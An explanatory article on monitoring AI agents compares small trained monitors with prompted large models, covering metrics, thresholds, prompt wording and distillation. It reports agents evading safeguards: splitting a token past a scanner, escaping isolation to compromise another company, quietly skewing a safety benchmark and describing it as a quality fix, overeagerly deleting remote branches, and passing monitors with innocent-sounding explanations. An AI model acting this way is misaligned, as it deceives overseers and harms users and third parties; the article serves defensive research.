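# Small specialised monitors and large general models for overseeing AI agents

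## What an agent monitor does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and emits either text or a tool call, and any tool output is added to the conversation for the next step (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The full record of one run, called a trajectory, contains the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs.

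Agents can now work this way for hours or days, longer than anyone will watch. So developers add a monitor, a second system that reads all or part of the trajectory and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Some monitors are small models trained for this one job, and others are large general models that follow written instructions. Anyone who runs agents at scale has to choose between them or combine them, based on what each kind catches and misses and how much it costs.

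Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a code base, and it can exist on the programmer's own machine, on a shared remote server, or on both. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a command to delete them. Nothing here was malicious, but the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. A monitor between the agent and the command line would read the request and the delete command and return a score, and the command would not run if the score was above a certain threshold.

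Anthropic lists several ways an agent can arrive at such a command: overeagerness, an honest mistake about how far the effects reach, hostile instructions planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), and a goal of the model's own. The field of AI control concentrates on the last of these. Experimenters give an agent an ordinary main task and, in some runs, a harmful side task to pursue in secret. They then test whether a monitor rates the runs with a side task as more suspicious than those without one.

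### Size and preparation

The size of a monitor's underlying model and its preparation are separate choices, though discussions often merge them. Developers adjust the weights of a trained monitor on examples of agent behaviour, but give a prompted monitor only written instructions. Both kinds exist in small and large sizes.

Monitors can be small or large, and trained or prompted. Ferrao and Kumar (2026) test three of the four combinations in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*. Their small trained monitor, Gleipnir 4B, is Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, trained on several thousand agent trajectories. Their small prompted monitor is the same Qwen3.5-4B without that training, given an instruction and asked for a verdict. Their large prompted monitor is Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from Anthropic that they use for comparison. *Constitutional Black-Box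 Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) covers the fourth combination, a large trained monitor, in a pilot with Kimi K2.6, a very large open-weight model. The pilot's training pool held 2,000 examples, and the correct answer was 1 for every harmless trajectory and 10 for every scheming one.

The labels are slightly imprecise. A trained monitor may still take instructions as input, and both Gleipnir monitors receive a written description of harmful behaviour with every trajectory. "Small" is also relative, since the larger Gleipnir monitor has 27 billion parameters.

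### What a monitor reads

An action-only monitor reads what the agent visibly did, but developers differ on what that includes. Ferrao and Kumar include the user's messages, the agent's messages and the tool outputs. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex gets a similar compact transcript without the agent's hidden reasoning. The check in Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

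Anthropic deliberately withheld the agent's own messages from the monitor because they may contain persuasive excuses, and tool outputs because they can carry planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it instead withheld the user's messages too, the monitor missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. So more text does not always make a better monitor, but too little can leave it without information it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, a monitor without tool outputs cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

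A chain-of-thought monitor also reads the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be "far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also see promise in it but warn that it may be fragile and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Reading the reasoning should help most when an agent is hiding something but writes it down there. It might not have helped much with the branches, because overeager behaviour, as Anthropic points out, involves no hostile reasoning and looks like sensible problem-solving that has gone past what the user authorised.

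Some monitors read the agent's internal activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes its input. Very small classifiers that read them are called probes. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents the model from someone else usually does not have.

### Before the action or after it

The check in Claude Code runs before the action and can block it. Anthropic has made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The Codex reviewer also runs before the action, but it only checks actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI,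 of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Blocking can prevent harm outright. The price is that each check delays the agent and each false alarm interrupts harmless work.

Other monitors review actions that have already happened. For its internal training and evaluation runs, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Although this is quick for a security team, it is much too slow to save a remote branch.

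A monitor that reviews actions afterwards has more evidence to use than one that blocks them as they happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a scanner blocked one of the company's models after detecting an authentication token, a kind of password, in the model's actions. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled the token when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and the evasion was visible only in the sequence. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows and can pause the session, so it falls between blocking and later review.

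Pramod and colleagues count a flag only if it comes between the agent's first commitment to a harmful action and the completion of the harm. In one of their trajectories, the agent drafts a phishing email, at message 25 commits to sending it, collects the passwords that come back, and at message 68 mails out the stolen data. A flag at message 1 is too early because the agent has not yet committed to anything harmful, and a flag at message 71 is too late. This window had a median length of 10 messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and 2 messages for prompt injections.

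### Threshold, recall and false alarms

Most monitors return a number, so somebody has to decide how high the number must be before anything happens. That cut-off is the threshold. Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold:

- The false-positive rate is the number of harmless cases flagged, divided by all harmless cases.
- Recall is the number of harmful cases flagged, divided by all harmful cases. (Some developers report the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus recall.)

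Lowering the threshold can only raise both rates or leave them where they are. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, condenses the curve into one number. The AUROC is also the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with S⁺ for the score of a harmful case and S⁻ for that of a harmless one:

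AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

An area under the curve of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the area covers the whole curve, including thresholds nobody would use because the monitor would flag half of all harmless actions.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can catch fewer harmful actions at the false-positive rate an operator can tolerate. Suppose monitor A scores 5% of harmless actions above every harmful one and ranks the rest perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.95, but if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless actions, it catches nothing. Suppose monitor B scores 80% of harmful actions above every harmless one and the other 20% at random. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.90, but it catches 80% of harmful actions at the same 1% false-positive rate.

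Gao tested a real probe that performed similarly to monitor A. The probe read an agent that had just seen a planted instruction and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore labels the test too small. The two figures also measure different things, since the AUROC compares single attempts while the alarm rate applies to cases of ten attempts each. Still, an operator could not have told from the AUROC alone that the probe would miss every harmful case at that threshold.

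Researchers have two common remedies, both of which average recall only over false-positive rates that an operator might use. Partial AUROC up to 20%, which Ferrao and Kumar write as pAUROC@20, is the average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1. For log-scaled AUROC, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, average recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas in pAUROC@20 all rates below 1% together get a twentieth of the weight.

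The two imaginary monitors come out like this:

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| pAUROC@20 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Log-scaled AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 0% | 80% |

Cunningham and colleagues consider recall at a single false-positive rate, the measure in the last row, too noisy. Ferrao and Kumar's results include an example. On a set of 40 attacks and 43 harmless trajectories, they counted an attack as caught only if it scored above every harmless trajectory. The large model Kimi K3 caught none because it had given one harmless trajectory a higher score than any attack, but its pAUROC@20 was level with that of a monitor that did catch some.

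The effects of a monitor's size and its preparation need to be measured separately. On six benchmarks not used in training, Ferrao and Kumar found that training raised a 4B model's mean pAUROC@20 from 0.618 to 0.770. A 27B model from the same family, prompted but not trained as a monitor, scored 0.890. Comparing only the trained 4B model with the prompted 27B model would have hidden the gain from training. The 27B model was also from a newer release, so size may not explain the whole difference between them.

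A false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per trajectory. Suppose a monitor checks every action and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over a harmless trajectory of ten actions, and 64% over one of twenty. Gao notes that the chance can be as low as 5% if the false alarms are all concentrated in the same trajectories. Per-action and per-trajectory rates are therefore not comparable, even when papers call both the false-positive rate.

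### When harm is rare

Researchers include many harmful runs in benchmarks, but harm is rare in ordinary use. If a monitor's error rates are the same in both settings, a larger share of its alarms will be false in ordinary use.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 8 of the harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so about 0.8% of its alarms are real. Reviewing all the alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours. On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, the same monitor at the same threshold would raise 800 true alarms and 10 false ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be real.

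Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both settings, which is a good reason to report them. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, because it changes with the share of harmful cases in the test.

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,500 harmless actions. Few tests could confirm a rate that low. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Gao calculates that an operator needs 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299 cases and a limit of 0.008% requires about 37,000.

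An operator can also send the monitor fewer harmless actions. In the Codex snapshot, 7.2% of actions reached the reviewer. At that share, the monitor would check 7,200 of the 100,000 actions above and raise about 72 false alarms at the same 1% rate. The real rate could be higher, because harmless actions that need to leave a sandbox probably look more suspicious than average. If all ten harmful actions were among those reviewed, one alarm in ten would be real. But some might not be reviewed, because, as Trębacz and colleagues note, a model that hides its intent may do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not sent to the reviewer.

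## Prompted general models as monitors

A prompted monitor is quick to build because the developer needs no training examples. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* includes a one-sentence prompt for a suspicion score between 1 and 10, though most prompts are longer.

### From transcript to alarm

A trajectory from the same work illustrates what such a monitor has to judge. A language model wrote it as practice material featuring a misbehaving agent. A user asks the agent to compare two AI models on several benchmarks, including a new safety benchmark with 1,250 questions. The agent finds 58 duplicate questions whose copies have different difficulty ratings. It removes the duplicates by always keeping the easier copy, which makes both models look safer than they are. It then describes the change to the user as an improvement in data quality.

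The monitor's prompt usually starts with the policy, a description of the behaviour to look for. The definition of scheming used for this trajectory requires that the agent both pursues a goal that conflicts with its task and actively conceals this. A policy based on that definition would not cover an agent that deleted the harder questions through carelessness, but a policy against unauthorised changes to benchmarks would.

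The prompt gives the transcript after the policy, then the question and the format for the answer. In this case, the transcript leaves out the agent's private reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a score. When monitors in this experiment caught an agent, they had often detected needlessly complicated code or a mismatch between what the agent reported to the user and what it did. Agents that openly disclosed a suspicious action and described it as harmless, as the agent with the duplicates did, often got past the monitors.

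A program then extracts the number from the reply. When there was no number because the model had refused to answer or ignored the format, the researchers entered a 5. On a live system, the operator would have to decide whether a refusal blocks the action or lets it through.

Whether a score of 7 for the benchmark trajectory raises an alarm depends on how the monitor scores harmless work. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) ran each monitor on 620 harmless trajectories and set its threshold to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, so at most 31 of them could score above it. If more than 31 harmless trajectories get a 7 or higher, the threshold has to be at least 7, and the benchmark trajectory does not raise an alarm. A new model or prompt can shift all the scores, so the operator has to recalculate the threshold after either change.

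A monitor can also describe an attack correctly and still score it too low. Ben-Levi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort 1,200 missed attacks, 200 from each of six inexpensive monitor models. The monitor had not noticed the attack at all in 621 cases and had noticed only part of it in 34. In the other 545 (45%), it had found the evidence but judged it wrongly. In 273 of these it described the harmful behaviour but accepted the agent's innocent explanation, and in 272 it recognised the attack but scored it below the threshold. Other researchers had already refined these attacks against monitors, so cruder attacks might produce a different mix.

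### A written rating or a token probability

A monitor does not have to write its score. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. If the prompt allows only two answers, 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful, a program can read the logits of these two tokens, z0 and z1, and ignore all the others. The score is then the probability of a 1 given that the answer is one of the two:

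s = e^z1 / (e^z0 + e^z1)

The value of s depends only on the difference between the logits. It is 0.5 when they are equal, about 0.88 when z1 is higher by 2, and about 0.12 when z1 is lower by 2. The model runs once over the prompt and generates no text.

Ferrao and Kumar compared both kinds of score on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with no training as a monitor. They tested each kind with and without asking the model to write out its reasoning first, on the same six benchmarks they used for their trained monitors.

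| Output | pAUROC@20 | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision token | 0.698 | 0.885 | 50% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.486 | 0.759 | 24% |
| Reasoning, then decision token | 0.692 | 0.861 | 49% |
| Reasoning, then rating from 0 to 10 | 0.666 | 0.861 | 31% |

Reasoning closed most of the gap between the rating and the decision token in pAUROC@20, but not in recall at 1%, and it did not improve the decision-token scores. The rating's coarse scale seems to explain little of the gap. When Ferrao and Kumar rounded the decision-token scores to one decimal, which leaves eleven possible values, as in the rating, pAUROC@20 fell by only 0.014. They guess that a rating mixes how sure the model is with how bad the behaviour would be, so a model might write a 4 either when it is certain of a trivial offence or when it half suspects a serious one. This remains a guess,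 because the rating instructions also differed in other ways (they described five bands of scores instead of the two labels), and the comparison covers only one small model.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* found that a rating from 1 to 10 clearly beat a binary verdict at low false-positive rates. This seems to be the opposite result, but the paper used the written verdict, which can take only two values. If a model answers "harmful" for 8% of harmless trajectories and the operator can accept only 1%, no threshold will help. The probability the model assigns to "harmful" is continuous, so the operator can set the threshold anywhere.

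Written ratings have a milder form of this problem, because models give many trajectories the same few scores. Suppose 4% of harmless trajectories score 7 and 0.5% score 8 or more. An operator who can accept false alarms on 2% of harmless trajectories must set the threshold at 8, and so misses every attack that scored 7. Running the monitor several times and averaging the scores makes them finer-grained and less noisy. In a test by Ben-Levi and colleagues, averaging three scores instead of using one raised recall at a 5% false-positive rate from 51% to 58% for Qwen3.6-Flash, from 43% to 46% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18% to 23% for GPT-4.1-mini.

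With many of the strongest models, developers can only use a written rating. Ferrao and Kumar found that OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory whose programming interface returns token probabilities for current models, and only with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6.2 Astra and several related models do not allow. Developers can freely read the logits of open-weight models, some of which are strong. Kimi K2.6 reached 0.919 with a decision token and no training as a monitor, compared with 0.942 for Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote out its reasoning and a rating.

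### How much the wording matters

A prompted monitor's policy is plain text, so an operator who discovers a new kind of misbehaviour can add a sentence about it and run the new version the same day. With a trained monitor, the same change may require new examples and another round of training. But small changes to a prompt's wording can change error rates substantially, and not always in the intended direction.

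*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs of responses to the same task, one with misbehaviour and one without. Some of the bad responses break safety rules, for instance by helping with a harmful request or containing insecure code. In others, a model that had solved a problem correctly switches to the wrong answer when given a misleading hint. The rest exploit a loophole in how the task will be graded. Nearly all the tasks involve question answering, code or problem-solving, so the benchmark tests how well monitors judge content more than how well they judge an agent's actions.

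The monitors answered true or false. Yang and colleagues report the miss rate (1 minus recall) and the false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate). Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had low miss rates, while gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast rarely flagged a harmless response. The two rates had a correlation of −0.54 across the 22 models, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms.

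Four of the models were also tested on the benchmark with three different prompts. The plain prompt described the model as a "rigorous safety auditor" and asked for a verdict without defining misbehaviour. The evidence prompt required exact quotations to support the verdict. The third prompt added a few labelled examples to the plain prompt.

| Model | Miss rate: plain / evidence / examples | False-alarm rate: plain / evidence / examples |
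|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 25% / 18% | 32% / 50% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 13% / 22% | 41% / 53% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 7% / 11% | 36% / 58% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 20% / 30% | 39% / 36% / 29% |

The evidence prompt included an instruction to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient, but the false-alarm rate still rose by 12 to 22 percentage points in three of the four models. In those three, it rose by more percentage points than the detection rate did. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model told to produce quotations reads too much into whatever it can quote. With the same prompt, the fourth model, Qwen3-14B, caught more misbehaviour and raised fewer false alarms, so an operator cannot assume that a wording tested on one model will work on another.

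False alarms on a third or more of harmless responses would make any of these monitors useless where harm is rare. But the figures probably make prompted monitors look worse than they are. The models are old, the plain prompt contained almost no policy, and some of the labels are doubtful. For the harmful requests, Yang and colleagues took pairs of answers that human raters had compared and counted the preferred one as harmless, even though both answers in a pair could be harmful.

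The benchmark also includes two versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version missed markedly more misbehaviour than the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model and DeepSeek-v3.1, both much larger, hardly differed in how much they missed. This agrees with what Ferrao and Kumar saw with their 9B model, that reasoning can help a small model a good deal when it has to write out its score. But a lower miss rate alone is weak evidence of better judgement, since a monitor can also lower its miss rate by flagging more of everything.

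Ben-Levi and colleagues added a description of how the agent might try to deceive the monitor, written in three tones, and found that its effect also depended on the model. GPT-4.1-mini caught 18% of attacks without the description, 31% with a neutral version and 14% with a sceptical one. GPT-5.4-mini caught 43% without it, 42% with the neutral version and 60% with the sceptical one. These figures come from 200 attacks and 200 harmless trajectories at a 5% false-positive rate, so each threshold depends on about ten harmless cases. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise, though the rise from 43% to 60% is probably too large to be.

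### Choosing a prompt and a model

Trying a handful of prompts seems to achieve most of the possible improvement. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* ranked 15 prompts, 12 written by models and 3 by hand, on synthetic trajectories, then tested the best ones on runs in which agents had used real tools. For Kimi K2.6, picking the best of the 15 raised pAUROC@20 by 0.19 over a minimal prompt. Further rounds of human editing and automatic prompt rewriting brought no clear gain, except for one human-edited prompt on one of the two synthetic data sets. Some of the rewritten prompts did worse on the real-tool runs. When the editors fixed one kind of error, other kinds appeared elsewhere.

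GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed comparably as monitors with a variety of basic prompts, so the researchers kept all three in the search. But they also call the monitor model a source of "significant variation", and they kept the model fixed when comparing prompts. Models that perform similarly on average can still respond differently to a particular prompt, as the four in AutoMonitor-Bench did.

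A model's generation and size make a larger difference. Ferrao and Kumar reprint scores from earlier work in which prompted models reasoned and then gave a rating. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored between 0.899 and 0.942 on pAUROC@20. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.802, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.794 and 0.752. An operator who can afford a current frontier model may therefore not need to worry much about which company made it, but should expect worse performance from an older or smaller model.

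### Long transcripts

Agents now produce transcripts that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and the harmful part may be a single command. Ben-Levi and colleagues cite *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) for the finding that monitors become less accurate as the amount of harmless material around a dangerous action grows.

Ferrao and Kumar's results support the same conclusion. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue secret side tasks with office and web tools, the prompted model Kimi K3 had a pAUROC@20 of 0.663 on the shortest quarter of the trajectories and 0.499 on the longest. Length may not explain the whole drop. One task, about booking flights for conference visitors, accounts for 39% of the trajectories and was unusually hard for monitors to judge, so a quarter with more of these trajectories would score lower at any length. The drop could also be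 worse on much longer runs, because the test set contained no trajectory above 28,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that works for hours.

One remedy is an extract-and-evaluate monitor, in which a first model reads the whole transcript and picks out the suspicious steps, and a second model scores only those steps. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, in each role. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the AUROC was 0.68. Using GPT-5.4-mini only in the first role left the AUROC at 0.68, while using it only in the second raised the AUROC to 0.80, nearly the 0.81 reached with GPT-5.4-mini in both. An operator can therefore use the stronger model only on the short excerpt. But the first model must still find the right steps, and the 621 attacks that went entirely unnoticed in the count above were all missed by monitors of this type.

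### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI prompts GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, which is few enough for a team of human reviewers to handle and far below the false-alarm rates in AutoMonitor-Bench.

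It is harder to tell how much the monitor misses. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported, which is good evidence that it catches misbehaviour people can notice. But an agent that hid its actions from both the staff and the monitor would not appear in either count, so the absence of top-level alerts is consistent with either no scheming or skilful scheming. The monitor also reviews actions only after they have run, though OpenAI wants to make it faster so that it could eventually check them beforehand.

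A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Ferrao and Kumar point out, OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors that would have warned its security staff over a day in advance, but it was not running them on those evaluations. In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and to every use of its then upcoming model Astra. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

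Monitors that read the agent's reasoning may not stay this useful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on them is "progressively diminishing", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. In OpenAI's evaluations, newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

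## Training a small model to monitor agents

Many operators could not afford to monitor their agents as heavily as OpenAI does. A small model costs far less per check, but it judges agents poorly when given only a prompt. Developers therefore train small models on examples of agent behaviour labelled by a person or a stronger model.

### Guard models

An operator can start with a small model already trained for a related purpose, such as a guard model. Guard models label text as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories, like hate speech or help with making weapons. Meta's LlamaGuard models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Guard are examples, and companies mostly use them to filter messages between people and chatbots.

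Guard models transfer badly to agents. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested six of them for *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) on ATBench, its own benchmark of 1,000 agent trajectories, about half of them unsafe. LlamaGuard3-8B caught 3.8% of the unsafe trajectories and Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4%. ShieldAgent, the best of the six, caught 81% but also flagged more than half of the safe ones. An earlier paper from the same project, *AgentDoG* (2026), reports a similarly low 6.8% for LlamaGuard3-8B.

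The likely reason is that whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what the user requested. A command that deletes remote branches contains no hateful or dangerous language, and is harmful only if the user wanted to keep those branches. A model trained to recognise harmful content has had little training in comparing actions with requests.

### A guard model trained on trajectories

With AgentDoG 1.5, the laboratory tried to keep the guard model's categories but train on whole agent runs. The model comes in four sizes, from 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters. A run counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe, and as safe if the agent encountered a planted instruction and ignored it.

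A separately trained version also labels unsafe trajectories with the risk source (where the danger came from), the failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and the real-world harm. For the deleted branches, the three labels might be an ambiguous request, an action beyond the authorised scope, and damage to a system.

The training trajectories are synthetic. A program picks one category for each of the three labels. A language model then plans a task and the point at which the risk enters, and writes out a run in which the agent either succumbs to the risk or handles it properly. GPT-5.4 adds step-by-step reasoning to each example, and the small model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the verdict.

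The laboratory cut this pool to about 1,000 examples. For each of a small set of test prompts, it paired a judgement that identifies the risk with one that misses it. It used these pairs to calculate the direction in which to move the weights to make the correct judgement more likely than the wrong one. It then scored every training example by how strongly its gradient pointed in that direction (the dot product of the two) and kept the highest-scoring examples.

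These are the results on ATBench. The rates for safe trajectories follow from the precision and recall that the laboratory reports.

| Model | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories flagged | Failure mode named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 21% | 29% | 3.0% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 69% | 48% | 18.4% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 80% | 35% | 27.5% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 8B | 81% | 39% | 24.6% |
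| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B, one model for both tasks | 76% | 19% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 87% | 40% | 13.5% |

Training raised a 4B model's accuracy from slightly below 50% to 72.4%, close to GPT-5.4's 73.7%. Its accuracy also rose from 81.0% to 92.2% on R-Judge, an older benchmark from other researchers. The 8B version does no better than the 4B, probably because it starts from Llama 3.1, a much older model than the 4B's Qwen3.5.

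False alarms on a third of safe trajectories are still too many for live use. The rate on ordinary work is probably lower, because the safe trajectories in ATBench often contain a risk that the agent handled well, and these are harder to recognise as safe than runs with no risk.

AgentDoG's diagnoses are much less accurate than its safe-or-unsafe verdicts. The 4B model correctly identified the risk source in 75.2% of unsafe trajectories and the harm in 62.9%, but the failure mode in only 27.5%. That last figure is well above chance, since the training data cover 21 failure modes. It is also twice GPT-5.4's figure, but GPT-5.4 was not trained on the laboratory's categories, whereas AgentDoG was trained on data made in much the same way as the benchmark. A reviewer could make some use of the risk source in an AgentDoG alert, but should expect the failure mode to be wrong nearly three times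 in four.

The single model trained for both tasks was the best in its family at judging whether something had gone wrong, but among the worst at identifying what. The laboratory had not tuned it for diagnosis, but a monitor can evidently get better at detecting problems while remaining poor at identifying them.

### Training on one labelled token

AgentDoG writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Developers can also skip the reasoning and train only the decision token, whose score s is the probability of a 1 (harmful). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is −log s if the label is harmful and −log(1 − s) if it is harmless.

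Experimenters don't need to label runs from control experiments by hand, because they know which runs they gave a harmful side task. Ferrao and Kumar used such labels to train Qwen3.5-4B for comparison with their main method. Training raised its mean pAUROC@20 across their six test benchmarks from 0.618 to 0.716, averaged over three runs.

A label of 0 or 1 doesn't show how clear a case is. An agent that emails a password file to a stranger gets a 1, and so does an agent that slightly weakens one setting in a long configuration file. Training on these labels pushes the model to be equally certain about both.

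### Gleipnir and its teacher

In their main method, Ferrao and Kumar train small models, the Gleipnir monitors, to reproduce a stronger model's judgements instead of the labels. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher. Their teacher is Kimi K3, a large general model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

They used 8,688 trajectories, half of them harmful, which Sinha and colleagues had assembled from five collections. The largest two cover the administration of Linux machines and programming tasks with a hidden side effect. Kimi K3 read each trajectory together with a description of harmful behaviour about 950 tokens long, and answered 0 or 1 without reasoning first. Ferrao and Kumar stored the probability it gave to a 1, which they call p. The small model then reads the same trajectory, gives its own probability s, and incurs the loss

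L = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

When p is exactly 1 or 0, this is the same loss as with labels. Suppose instead that the teacher gave a harmful trajectory p = 0.7. The loss is then smallest at s = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at s = 0.99. With a label of 1, the same move from 0.7 to 0.99 would reduce the loss from 0.36 to 0.01. Training on labels (hard targets) therefore pushes the small model's scores towards 0 or 1 on every trajectory, while training on the teacher's probabilities (soft targets) teaches it to give intermediate scores in doubtful cases.

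The method needs a teacher whose API returns token probabilities, which rules out Claude and many other leading models. Sinha and colleagues had distilled text instead, so they could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini wrote four analyses of each trajectory, each ending in a score from 0 to 10, and another model picked the best one for the monitor to imitate. Their monitor scored 0.684, while Gleipnir 4B, trained from the same base model (Qwen3.5-4B), scored 0.770. Gleipnir also doesn't write an analysis, so each check takes much less compute.

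Ferrao and Kumar used the labels only to clean the data. They counted the teacher's verdict as harmful if p was at least 0.5, and dropped every trajectory whose label disagreed with that verdict. This removed 852 trajectories and left 7,836. Some of the disagreements may be teacher errors, and others may come from runs labelled as attacks in which little of the attack is visible.

The benefit of this filter is uncertain. One 4B run with the filter scored 0.896 on the validation set, the data used to choose between versions, while one without it scored 0.846. On the test benchmarks, the filter raised the score only from 0.776 to 0.788. Three runs that differed only in data order ranged from 0.777 to 0.813, so the gain on the benchmarks could be chance. Ferrao and Kumar also did not compare the filter with removing 852 trajectories at random.

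### The training run

Ferrao and Kumar trained a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the existing ones, and left the base models' weights unchanged. If W is a weight matrix in the model, the adapted model uses W plus a multiple of BA, where B and A are two thin matrices learned in training. They used a rank of 128, so for a W of 4,096 by 4,096, B and A together hold about one million numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

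Training consisted of one pass over the data, in 245 updates of 32 trajectories each. On a single Nvidia B200, a data-centre GPU, this took about one hour for the 4B model and about four and a half hours for the 27B model. Gleipnir 4B is the average of three such runs, so training it took about three hours, plus about one more for a final pass that adapted it to less demanding, low-precision arithmetic. These times exclude computing the teacher's probabilities, but that has to be done only once, and Ferrao and Kumar have published the results.

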